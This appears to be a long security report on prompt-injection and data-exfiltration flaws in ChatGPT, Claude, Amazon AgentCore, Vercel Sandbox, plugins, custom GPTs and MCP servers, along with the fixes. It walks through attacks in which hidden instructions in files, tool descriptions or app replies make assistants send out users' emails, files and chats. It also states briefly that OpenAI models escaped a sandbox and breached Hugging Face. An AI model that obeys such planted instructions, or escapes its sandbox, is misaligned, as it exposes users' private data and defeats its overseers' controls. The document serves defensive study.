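An attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation containing the instruction, or use a custom GPT configured with it. When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it but also collected a task that the attacker had left in the package service, carried it out with the victim's permissions, and left the result there for the attacker.

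In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and delivered it to the attacker's session within a single turn of the conversation. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the victim's only clue was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT logged after it had read the email.

This attack would have been harder to spot from the network than the DNS leak. The data went from one ChatGPT account to another through OpenAI's own systems, so the attacker did not need an outside server, and monitoring for suspicious traffic leaving the company would have found nothing.

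The user also did not have to upload anything sensitive. ChatGPT fetched the emails from Gmail through a connected app, then sent them out through the container. The container's network rules therefore help protect everything the assistant can read, and they matter more with each account a user connects.

OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the Artifactory installation, and the channel had closed by the time the researchers finished their report. The AI Wire reported that ordinary chats could no longer install packages by the end of August. The shutdown may be the reason, but the timing is the only evidence for a connection. Shutting down the service was a thorough repair, but if it also ended package installation, users lost a useful feature.

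medianet reports that Check Point traces to the same internal service the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an AI company whose systems OpenAI's own models broke into after escaping a sandbox.

### Anthropic's exception for its own service

Anthropic gave Claude's code interpreter network access in 2025. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that the access was on by default for certain plans. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed access to a short list of domains. Johann Rehberger, who had reported the 2023 attack on ChatGPT's uploaded files, noticed that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API, which developers use to send requests to Claude.

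Anthropic's API accepts file uploads from anyone with an Anthropic account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger hid instructions in a document and asked Claude to summarise it. Claude followed the instructions, saving the user's last conversation as a file and uploading it to Rehberger's account. The network filter allowed the upload because connections to Anthropic were permitted. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes, enough to send most documents in full.

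The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then repeatedly refused it as suspicious until Rehberger made the request look more harmless. The network rule did not block any of the attempts.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. An hour later, the company closed the report as a model safety issue outside the scope of its bounty programme. Rehberger objected that the fault lay in the default network settings and wrote: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October, Anthropic reversed its position, confirmed that such reports were in scope, and blamed a mistake in its process for the closure.

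Rehberger had the better argument, because Anthropic had decided which destinations to trust and so could tighten the rule without making Claude better at recognising attacks. Anthropic's documentation already warned that malicious instructions could make Claude send out private information. It advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly, which puts a lot of responsibility on users, even if they have only asked for a summary.

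The same exception caused another problem in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a file that seems to contain instructions for analysing them. Hidden text in the file makes Cowork upload the user's largest document, a loan estimate with partial social security numbers, to an attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval at any point.

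The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test with a different cover story, PromptArmor got customer records out through Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding but had not fixed it. Cowork ran the code in a virtual machine that blocked most but not all outgoing traffic, so the attack succeeded without defeating the virtual machine. This fits Anthropic's later admission that its traffic filter had failed.

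### Amazon's sandbox mode

Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service includes a code interpreter for companies that build their own AI agents. Customers could choose a network setting called Sandbox mode, which Amazon originally described as providing "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that this mode blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS lookups, the same gap as in ChatGPT's container.

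In the company's first test, a connection from the sandbox appeared to fail, but the researchers checked their own server and found that it had received the lookup. A tester who read only the error message inside the sandbox would have wrongly concluded that the sandbox passed the test.

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, separately reported the same gap in November 2025 and identified its cause. The interpreter had to exchange data with S3, Amazon's storage service. Programs find S3 by looking up its name, so Amazon had to allow some lookups. It did not restrict them to Amazon's own names, and Unit 42's test successfully looked up Google's address.

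The damage depended on the permissions Amazon's customer had given the interpreter. BeyondTrust found that the default role in Amazon's starter toolkit, which other published examples also used, could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and every password or key in its secrets store. A hidden instruction in an uploaded spreadsheet could therefore have exposed that data too. Unit 42 argues that the word "sandbox" made this worse because customers gave broad permissions to an interpreter they believed was cut off from the internet.

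Amazon Web Services (AWS), the part of Amazon that runs AgentCore, changed course several times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces it |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix and is working on a better one |
| 23 December | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
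| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the channel |

AWS rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and gave the researcher a $100 voucher for its merchandise shop. It said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that S3 operations needed DNS. For customers who wanted complete isolation, it recommended a different network setting, which takes more work to configure.

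The reply explains why Amazon allowed lookups of S3's name, but not why it allowed lookups of any name on the internet. Over more than six months, AWS withdrew a fix and then decided against one, but it closed the channel within a month of publication. Work on the change may already have been under way, but the timing suggests that publicity helped.

AgentCore also runs each session in its own microVM, which BeyondTrust praised as stronger isolation than some competitors provide. The microVM kept the code away from the host but did not stop the data from leaving.

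### Two findings at Google

The published reports on Google concern related products and are less directly comparable. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Varonis found in Dialogflow CX, Google's service for building chatbots. Dialogflow's code environment could reach an internal service that issues cloud credentials. The credential the researchers obtained had few privileges, so the immediate risk was small, but a code sandbox should not be able to reach that internal service.

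More seriously, the same flaw let an attacker overwrite a file in the environment. Google's logs did not record the change or the injected code, so a customer would have found an attack hard to notice. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one later.

Tenable found a different route in Gemini, where an injected prompt could make the browsing tool request a page on an attacker's server with the user's private data in the request. Closing every exit from a code container would not have helped, because the data left through the browsing tool. ChatGPT's filter on long invented URLs, which Willison ran into in January, is meant to stop this kind of theft.

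Both findings are relevant to an evaluation of Gemini because its code interpreter and browsing tool are available in the same conversations, and an attacker can use whichever route is open. However, neither finding shows data leaving the container where Gemini runs code for users.

### An approved server that passes data on

Vercel Sandbox, which developers use to run code written by AI agents, puts each session in a microVM and enforces the allowlist from outside it, so an agent with full control of its own machine can't edit the list. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security start-up AIR found a way in October 2026 to get data out without violating the list.

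The method relied on digital certificates, which computers use to prove their identity to each other. A server that receives a certificate may contact another server while checking it. AIR's researchers designed a certificate that caused an approved server to send a request containing the stolen information to a server under an attacker's control. The sandbox's firewall did not block this because the sandbox itself had contacted only an approved address.

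AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak "very hard" to patch. He said Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix it. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account of its position comes only from AIR. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

Vercel had run a large public test of the same defences shortly before this finding. According to Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026), the company set aside $1 million for a contest from 18 August to 1 September and offered up to $50,000 for each flaw. The rules covered attacks on the network firewall as well as escapes from the microVM. Hoffman said the certificate flaw appeared to be long-standing, so it was probably present during the contest and was either missed or found but not fixed.

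### Trusted for one purpose, usable for another

In the ChatGPT, Claude, Amazon and Vercel cases, the sandbox could reach a service for a legitimate reason, but the service could also carry unrelated data. The access rules were based on whether a destination was trustworthy. They also needed to account for what the destination would do with the data it received and who else could read it.

A narrower rule would have closed most of these gaps without removing the feature:

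| Exception | What it was for | What else it could do | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookups (ChatGPT, Amazon) | Finding the services that the container needs | Carry messages to and from the owner of any domain | Answer only for approved names |
| Package service (ChatGPT) | Installing software | Store data that other accounts could read | Let containers read packages but not write |
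| Anthropic's API (Claude) | Using Anthropic's services | Accept uploads to anyone's account | Accept only the signed-in user's account |
| Approved server (Vercel) | Whatever the developer needs it for | Contact other servers while checking a certificate | No clear fix as of October 2026 |

Rehberger proposed the rule for Claude, and Anthropic is well placed to enforce it because it runs both the sandbox and the API. AWS already offers a DNS lookup filter to customers who choose its more isolated setting. The rule for the package service follows from the failure there, but OpenAI would also have to check less obvious ways of leaving a message, such as records of which packages a container had requested.

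Vercel's problem is harder because the approved server may belong to another company, which can change the server's behavior at any time. A developer could approve fewer servers or prevent the sandbox from sending certificates, but either step might break legitimate software. Permanently cutting off the network is the simplest alternative, but it would also block the packages and downloads for which providers made the exceptions.

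Data can leave the product by other routes even when the container has no network access. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that a flaw in ChatGPT's page preview, since patched, had let data bypass Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

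## Plugins, custom GPTs and connected apps

Network rules can stop a container from contacting external servers, but a plugin works by sending some of the user's data to another company's service. Security therefore depends on which service the model picks, how much of the conversation it sends, and whether it follows instructions in the service's response.

### How a plugin works

A ChatGPT plugin in 2023 had two files that OpenAI could read, a manifest and an interface description. Iqbal and colleagues reproduce both files for the travel site Kayak's plugin. The manifest contained the plugin's name, its login method, a link to its legal terms and a sentence about what it did. The interface description listed the requests the service accepted, such as a flight search, and the data each request needed, such as the place of departure. Both files included explanations in ordinary English. The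 program that answered the requests ran on the developer's own server, where OpenAI could not inspect it.

As soon as a user enabled a plugin, ChatGPT put the plugin's description and the list of requests it accepted into the model's context. The model used them to choose a plugin and fill in each request. ChatGPT could also include details in the request that the user had not typed, such as the user's country and state. The plugin's reply entered the same context as text, so the model might follow a sentence in it as an instruction.

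Each plugin manifest had one description for people and another for the model, and the two did not have to match. Tira, an online beauty shop, mentioned beauty products in the description for people but not in the model's, and ChatGPT sent it questions about groceries. The omission was probably careless, but a dishonest developer could have written mismatched descriptions on purpose, since users saw only the one meant for them.

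### The 2023 study of ChatGPT's plugins

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner listed possible attacks between a plugin and a user, a plugin and the platform, and two plugins. They started with attacks known from websites, phone apps and smart-home devices, and kept those that one of these parties could carry out against another. They then looked for new attacks using attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. They also included the platform as a possible attacker, because it could record a plugin's data or divert customers to its own service.

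To check their list of attacks against real products, the researchers downloaded the manifests and interface descriptions of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, and later added a few more. They read these by hand, noting what each plugin did, which accounts it linked to and what data it collected. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried the relevant feature. They revised the list whenever an attack proved infeasible or they found a new one.

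| What a plugin could do | Number of plugins |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Harvest user data | 35 |
| Hijack a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
| Hijack the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Hijack a user's machine | 2 |

These counts describe what the plugins could do if their makers were hostile. Iqbal and colleagues did not establish that any maker was hostile, and they did not attack anyone. The counts also depend on judgement, because a plugin that needs a lot of data for a legitimate purpose can look much like one built to harvest data.

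The two plugins in the last row managed users' servers. ChatSSHPlug asked for a password or private key. AutoInfra1 asked users to authorize its key on their server and then provide the server's address. Such tools need server access, but users were giving strangers complete control, and a break-in at either company could have exposed its customers.

The store also listed a plugin called Upskillr twice, with the same code but different developers. Its function clearly matched the website of one developer, upskillr.ai. Anyone who installed the other copy by mistake would have sent their requests to its developer instead. That copy's server did not respond, so the researchers could not tell whether the listing was an impostor or a mistake.

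PDF Exporter sent ChatGPT conversations to its server to turn them into PDF files. When the researchers tried it on a conversation containing login credentials, it sent those too. The plugin's privacy policy ruled out collecting personal information, but they found nothing in the interface description that would have filtered it out.

The demonstrated session hijack was very mild. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, included an instruction for ChatGPT to reply in English. With the plugin enabled, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English, even though it never called the plugin. A hostile developer could have put a more damaging instruction in the same place.

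OpenAI thanked the researchers but said the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk and that OpenAI should take them seriously. OpenAI's answer has some merit for the server-management plugins, where the danger was to the user's machine. It is much harder to accept for AMZPRO, because ChatGPT let an unused plugin control how it answered the user, and no plugin maker could fix that. At least one maker told the researchers that it had reported a problem to OpenAI that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

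The study did not test how well OpenAI reviewed new plugins. The researchers considered submitting a potentially malicious one but decided the risk to users was too great. They cite a public post indicating that a single person reviewed every plugin in the store.

### Login flaws

Many plugins act inside a user's account on another service. They usually get access through OAuth, a standard that lets the user grant it without sharing a password. The service issues a code, and anyone who holds it can obtain access. In March 2024, Salt Security (2024) reported three flaws in how ChatGPT and its plugins handled these codes.

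The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself, which did not check that the user had started a plugin installation before completing it, according to a report republished by Vulners. An attacker could get a malicious plugin installed in someone else's account, and ChatGPT might then forward that person's messages to the plugin.

The second flaw was in PluginLab, a toolkit for building plugins. PluginLab did not properly check who was requesting a code, so an attacker could get one that represented another user. Salt's researchers demonstrated this on AskTheCode, which connects ChatGPT to GitHub, where many companies keep their software. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker could reach the victim's source code without the victim clicking anything.

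The third flaw was that several plugins did not check the address a login code would go to. Salt's example was Charts by Kesem AI. In this attack, the victim did have to click a prepared link.

OpenAI and the plugin developers fixed all three flaws, and Salt Security found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. The 2023 study mostly examined what a hostile plugin could do, but these findings show that PluginLab and AskTheCode exposed their users without being hostile. SC Media reported that one mistake in a shared toolkit affected several plugins. None of the attacks relied on a model error, so a test that only tried to trick the model would have missed them.

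### Who decides when ChatGPT asks for approval

ChatGPT users could no longer install plugins after 19 March 2024. Actions, which connect a custom GPT to an outside service, kept the plain-language interface description used by plugins but had a more developed system of approval prompts.

According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, a developer can mark a request as "consequential", for instance if it books and pays for a hotel room. ChatGPT must then ask the user for confirmation every time. If the developer marks the request as not consequential, the user also gets an "always allow" button. If the developer doesn't mark a request, ChatGPT treats it as not consequential if it retrieves data and as consequential otherwise.

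This lets the developer control the label, even though the user may need protection from the developer. OpenAI's notes mention no check on the label, so a dishonest developer could presumably mark a payment as inconsequential and wait for users to press "always allow".

The default also protects better against unwanted changes than against data theft, because a request to retrieve information has to send some too. A flight search reveals where someone is going, and a badly or maliciously designed search could collect far more of the conversation. Microsoft uses a similar default for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Once the user has approved a plugin, Copilot retrieves data through it without asking again. For other requests, it displays the data it is about to send, so an attentive user can at least spot something that doesn't belong there. Developers can change this behaviour for individual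 operations.

Two of OpenAI's other rules for Actions address problems from 2023. The login page must be on the same domain as the service, with exceptions for Google, Microsoft and Adobe, so an Action can't easily send users to a fake login page for another company. OpenAI also tells developers not to write descriptions that encourage the model to use an Action when the user hasn't asked for that kind of service. Expedia had instructed ChatGPT to use its 2023 plugin for every travel question, and in a test ChatGPT did so without asking about the two other travel plugins the user had enabled. OpenAI lists the new guidance as a best practice and doesn't describe how it enforces it.

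Connected apps have finer controls. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: ask every time, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. OpenAI's examples of riskier actions include sending a message, deleting a file, changing who can see something, making a purchase and sharing sensitive personal information. ChatGPT may refuse such an action instead of asking. It seems to assess the risk itself rather than rely on the developer's label, which is an improvement. Users also can't normally make "allow everything" the default for all apps. But the setting that allows reading still lets an app receive search terms without a confirmation prompt, and those terms may contain private information.

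### How much data custom GPTs collect

*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions, using a language model to identify what data each Action collected. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more items, and a fifth collected more than ten. Several collected passwords or other sensitive information that OpenAI prohibits Actions from collecting. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed what they collected in their privacy policies.

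A GPT that collects ten items of data may need them all, since booking a flight could easily require that many. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) therefore used a language model to compare each GPT's data collection with its purpose. The model flagged 18 of 1,293 GPTs, or 1.4%, as possibly collecting something unnecessary. The most common type of data was the content of conversations, which 738 GPTs collected.

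That figure is probably too low. The model judged each GPT's purpose from instructions written by the GPT's own maker. If those instructions described exporting conversations, collecting them would appear justified, whatever the maker did with them afterwards. Neither survey could follow the data onto the makers' servers, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* states that the company does not audit or control how outside services use or store users' data.

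Each conversation with a custom GPT starts without the user's saved memories or earlier chats, which is a useful limit. But on the web, a user can bring a GPT into an existing conversation, and the GPT can then access everything already in it. Iqbal and colleagues showed the risk in 2023, when they mentioned a name, email address, date of birth and health problems to ChatGPT before asking for travel arrangements. ChatGPT sent all of it to a travel plugin called Magic, even though Magic had told ChatGPT that it didn't need to ask for personal information.

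### Surveys of Model Context Protocol servers

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. A developer runs an MCP server, which lists each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs. The application passes this list to the model, which selects which tools to call. This design closely resembles the 2023 plugin manifest, except that the same server can work with ChatGPT, Claude and many other products.

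*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) explains that developers host their ChatGPT apps as MCP servers. Flaws in MCP servers can therefore reach ChatGPT's users. But the public registries list many thousands of servers that are not in ChatGPT's directory, and some run on the user's own computer, so the rates below are not rates for ChatGPT apps.

Researchers have counted flaws in several ways. Hasan and colleagues scanned the code of 1,899 open-source servers, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). Li and Gao (*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, 2025) covered six registries. Kraishan (*Same Name, Different Server*, 2026) collected the whole official registry and scanned the two-thirds of its servers whose code was available. Padilla (*Exposed by Design*, 2026) tested servers running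 on the open internet.

| Survey | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | 7.2% with general flaws, 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 | 833 vulnerable, 18 with suspicious descriptions |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | 11.1% with a serious finding, about 7.6% after correction |
| Padilla | 414 | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |

The differences may come as much from the scanners as from the servers. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% correct. For command injection, where an attacker gets a server to run commands of their choosing, the figure was 17%. Kraishan therefore reduced each rate according to the scanner's accuracy, which lowered the 11.1% to 7.6%. The correction is rough because one person did all the checking, but an uncorrected rate could be wrong by a factor of six.

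Survey results also depend on which servers are included. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 valid projects and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned. Including these projects in a survey can make the servers people use look safer or more dangerous than they are.

The most common serious problem in Kraishan's census was network exposure without adequate access controls, which affected about 6.8% of servers after correction. Padilla reports that 91.8% of live servers lacked OAuth, but this figure covers only servers already on the internet, some of which may have used another kind of login or offered nothing private. Padilla also found 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls, which is harder to justify.

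### Hidden instructions and silent changes

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions for the model in a tool's description. It has attracted much attention, but surveys disagree about whether it is common. Hasan and colleagues reported a rate of 5.5%, which would be about 104 of 1,899 servers. Li and Gao found 18 suspicious descriptions among 67,057 servers, and Kraishan found no poisoning in 14,353.

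Kraishan's scanner looked for phrases like those in published attacks, so it would miss a disguised instruction. It flagged no cases, so Kraishan had no findings from which to measure its accuracy. The result is good evidence that crude poisoning was rare in the official registry in August 2026, but weak evidence about how common subtler attempts were.

A server can also change after the user has decided to trust it. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had silently changed a description or destination while keeping the same identifier. Most of these had rewritten their descriptions, and even correcting a typo would count. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved their connection to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover,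 and the protocol doesn't notify users of either.

The registry does not record tool definitions, so a developer could rewrite the text that the model reads without the change appearing in the registry's history.

OpenAI reviews apps before listing them, which should catch some bad ones. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the developer still controls the server and can change what it sends after the review. OpenAI gives some plugins an "OpenAI Verified" badge for quality, reliability and usefulness, but warns that the badge does not replace an organisation's own security review. Administrators can also import a catalogue of plugins from GitHub and have ChatGPT update it daily, so a plugin may change the day after they check it.

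### Tools that are safe only on their own

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that appear when a model uses several tools together. In its main example, one tool runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, and another saves files. Each seems reasonable, but an attacker can use the second to get a forbidden operation past the first tool's check. An ordinary code scanner misses this because neither tool calls the other, and the model or the user connects them only during a conversation.

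Their software analysed 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and reported 27,123 possible flaws, 31% of which involved a combination of tools. The researchers tried to reproduce 150 of the reports in an isolated environment and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved combinations. When they repeated those 19 attacks using only the last tool in each chain, none worked, which is good evidence that the combinations caused the problem. Most of the 27,123 reports are unconfirmed, and one server can account for many of them, so we can't tell from the total what share of servers is vulnerable.

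Zha and colleagues analysed combinations within a single server. ChatGPT users can connect apps from many companies, and Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a hostile one. They built a sightseeing app and a hotel-search app and connected both to their own accounts. The sightseeing app answered a question about Tokyo correctly but also left an instruction in the conversation. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT told the hotel app to search in Osaka. In a second version of the attack, ChatGPT called the hotel app even though the user had not asked for hotels.

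Both attacks worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, although one model needed different wording. The paper records whether each attack succeeded on each model, not how often, so a user's chance of falling victim is unknown. A victim would also struggle to identify the cause, because the wrong results would come from the non-malicious app.

Undocumented options in OpenAI's software could make the attack stronger by giving an app's message priority over the user's and hiding the app's message from view. Wang and colleagues told OpenAI about these options, but they still worked when the paper came out in June 2026. None of the third-party apps whose code the researchers could analyse was using them. OpenAI could presumably remove the options easily, but the basic attack works without them.

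The underlying problem, which AMZPRO revealed in 2023, is that everything in a conversation reaches the model as one stream of text. Iqbal and colleagues recommended then that each plugin run in its own sandbox, with a defined way to share information. Wang and colleagues propose much the same for apps. Sandboxing would make some useful tasks harder, such as finding a flight with one app and adding it to a calendar with another. It also would not fully solve the problem, because something has to check the text that passes between apps. Only a language model could judge what that text means, and the text might fool that model too.

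### What has changed since 2023

The need to give a plugin maker a password has probably declined the most. A user who connects a Gmail account signs in with Google and authorises ChatGPT, so the password never passes through the conversation. New business controls also help, because OpenAI turns off by default the permissions to upload plugins and to create ones that use MCP servers in Enterprise workspaces. Approval prompts have made it harder for an app to change something without the user noticing, at least in ChatGPT. MCP lets each application's developer decide whether to require approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that some applications require approval before an action, some restrict the model to a list of allowed tools, and some keep a log, which helps only after the damage is done.

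The confusion between duplicate plugins persists under MCP. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a malicious connector and a trusted one that both offer a tool for sending email. The malicious connector could intercept and copy a message while the user believed the trusted one had sent it. This is a scenario rather than a measured attack, but Li and Gao found that weak vetting and ownership checks at the registries let hostile or hijacked servers into the AI applications that use them.

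The number of apps and the damage they could do have both grown. ChatGPT had 268 plugins in June 2023. Its app directory grew from 122 apps in December 2025 to 888 by early May 2026. An app connected to a mailbox exposes far more than a shopping plugin did, as the theft of Gmail data through ChatGPT's package service showed. ChatGPT now uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant. When an incoming email starts a task, the user may not be there to notice that the model has picked the wrong plugin.

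## The page that displays the model's output

Output from the model, the container and connected apps all appears on one page, which would be fairly safe if it showed only plain text. ChatGPT's page also displays links, images, interactive charts and small working web pages, all while the user is signed in to their account.

### How an answer can leak data

Images were an early security problem because the browser automatically fetches any image in an answer that is stored on another server, and the address it requests can contain any text the model put there. An injected instruction can make the model add private data to that address, which sends the data to the other server without a click from the user. *A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) divides this process into two steps, the model writing the link and the page fetching the image, and a fixed rule suits only the second.

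Johann Rehberger calls this one of the most common weaknesses in products built on language models. In *Trust No AI* (2024), he lists eleven systems where he found it, including ChatGPT, Claude, Bing Chat and Google's Bard. Slack and Teams can leak data in a similar way because they automatically contact any posted link to preview it.

Testers now routinely check for this weakness. One test in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) gives an attack half marks if the agent displays the attacker's link but doesn't fill in the user's details. The lower score makes sense because a link without private data reveals little beyond the fact that someone opened the answer.

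Web developers have long treated text from strangers as dangerous, because it may contain code that the browser will run. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) argues that a model's output needs the same caution, since the model can now generate the hostile code. Its main remedy is to convert the output so that the browser shows any code as text. This works for an ordinary answer, but not for the HTML previews that ChatGPT gained in February 2026, because their purpose is to run the web page that the model has written.

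### How the browser confines a preview

Browsers separate websites by address, so code from one site normally can't read another site's pages or use its login. ChatGPT loads each preview from a different web address, so the browser treats it as an unrelated site even though it appears inside the chat.

The preview also sits in a restricted frame, a page within a page that the browser denies certain permissions. The main ChatGPT page has a further defence, a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the page may load scripts (programs that run inside web pages). If an attacker gets something onto the main page, this policy should stop it from running as code.

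Pages in separate frames can still send each other messages, and many legitimate features rely on this. The receiving page has to check who sent each message, because the browser also delivers messages from untrusted pages.

### A graph and a preview

In October 2026 the security firm Parameter found that a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the signed-in session of anyone who opened it. A preview in the conversation could not read the main page, as OpenAI intended. But the conversation could also contain an interactive graph, and drawing one loaded a mathematics library into the main page. The library accepted messages without checking who sent them, so the preview could use it to put the attacker's content on the main page, where the browser treated that content as part of ChatGPT.

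The content security policy blocked the attacker's code at first, but it allowed scripts from a few outside sites, and the researchers got one of those sites to return their code. According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), removing that site from the list of allowed sites would not have been enough, because previews could still have pushed content onto the main page.

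In a test between separate accounts, the code listed the victim's recent conversations, opened one that the victim had never shared, and sent part of it to the researchers' server. Parameter reported no attacks on real users. Goyal's claim that the code could essentially take over the account is a sound inference from these results, because the code could make the same requests as ChatGPT's own page.

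An early version of the attack was much less alarming because the victim would have had to connect or use an app that the researchers controlled. The sharing feature let an attacker deliver the attack through an ordinary link, sent by email or posted online. In the most reliable version, the victim had to open the link and click "Preview" once. In a later version, which the researchers reproduced three times, the victim only had to open the link.

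OpenAI responded quickly. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT: Geteilter Chat las fremde Konten aus*, Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October, and three days later OpenAI reproduced it and raised its severity from P2 to P1, the highest category. OpenAI repaired one of the two versions of ChatGPT's web page by 23 October and both by 26 October.

The reward was $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". The criticism seems fair, since OpenAI's top bounties are many times higher and this flaw exposed private conversations through a single link.

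### What Lockdown Mode restricts

OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with stricter protection against data theft. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for organisations such as large businesses, universities and healthcare providers. OpenAI said it was for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams, and that most people did not need it. In June, the company began offering it to personal accounts and smaller businesses too.

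The mode works by removing features, so it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, describes these changes:

| Feature | What changes in Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT sees only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not display images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
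| Deep research and agent mode | Both are off |
| Canvas | Users cannot give generated code access to the network |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis but can still analyse uploads |
| Apps on personal and smaller business accounts | ChatGPT blocks live access and changes to outside services when they conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which apps and actions remain available |

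The last two rows mean that an executive whose administrator has left many apps enabled could have more routes open than someone using Lockdown Mode on a personal account. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable any app they don't trust, or any action whose effects an attacker could see. For example, if ChatGPT can comment on a page that outsiders can read, an injected instruction could make it publish private data there.

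Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injections from reaching the model. A hostile instruction in an uploaded file can still distort an answer, even if it can't send anything out. The mode also does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing or network access in Codex. OpenAI's help page does not mention ChatGPT Work, so users can't learn from it whether the mode restricts that product's internet access.

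Users can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Memory still works in this mode, so a tester should check whether an instruction saved during a locked chat could take effect in an unlocked one. Tenable's memory attack makes this plausible, although it did not involve Lockdown Mode.

OpenAI says the mode should substantially reduce data theft but is not guaranteed to prevent it. Its help page attributes the remaining risk to enabled apps, new techniques and "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". Willison (2026) concluded in June that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users from a determined attacker. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some network features carry risks the industry cannot yet fully address, which supports this conclusion.

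### A way round Lockdown Mode

On 5 November 2026, Check Point reported that HTML previews had provided a way around these restrictions. OpenAI had introduced previews in the same month as Lockdown Mode, but *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they were not on the list of features the mode restricted.

OpenAI ran previews inside two nested frames, blocked them from reading ChatGPT's cookies or stored data, and required the user's approval before they could contact an outside site. The flaw was in how ChatGPT handled popup windows. Its code for intercepting them ran inside the page, where an attacker's code could bypass it. The browser permissions set for the frame still allowed popups and exempted them from the frame's restrictions. A popup could therefore contact an attacker's server even in Lockdown Mode.

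The consequences depended on how the victim used ChatGPT. In the older desktop app, ChatGPT Classic, a malicious custom GPT could send out chat messages while the victim talked to it. In a browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview. Attackers could also start the attack with a malicious prompt or a shared chat, and make the popup look like a ChatGPT update or login page.

TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* says in its headline that the researchers gained access to the "entire chat history", which probably means the history of the conversation in progress. Check Point told The Hacker News that its finding and Parameter's were different vulnerabilities in the same component, and that Parameter's let an attacker send requests to ChatGPT as the victim. An attacker would need an ability like that to collect the victim's other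 conversations.

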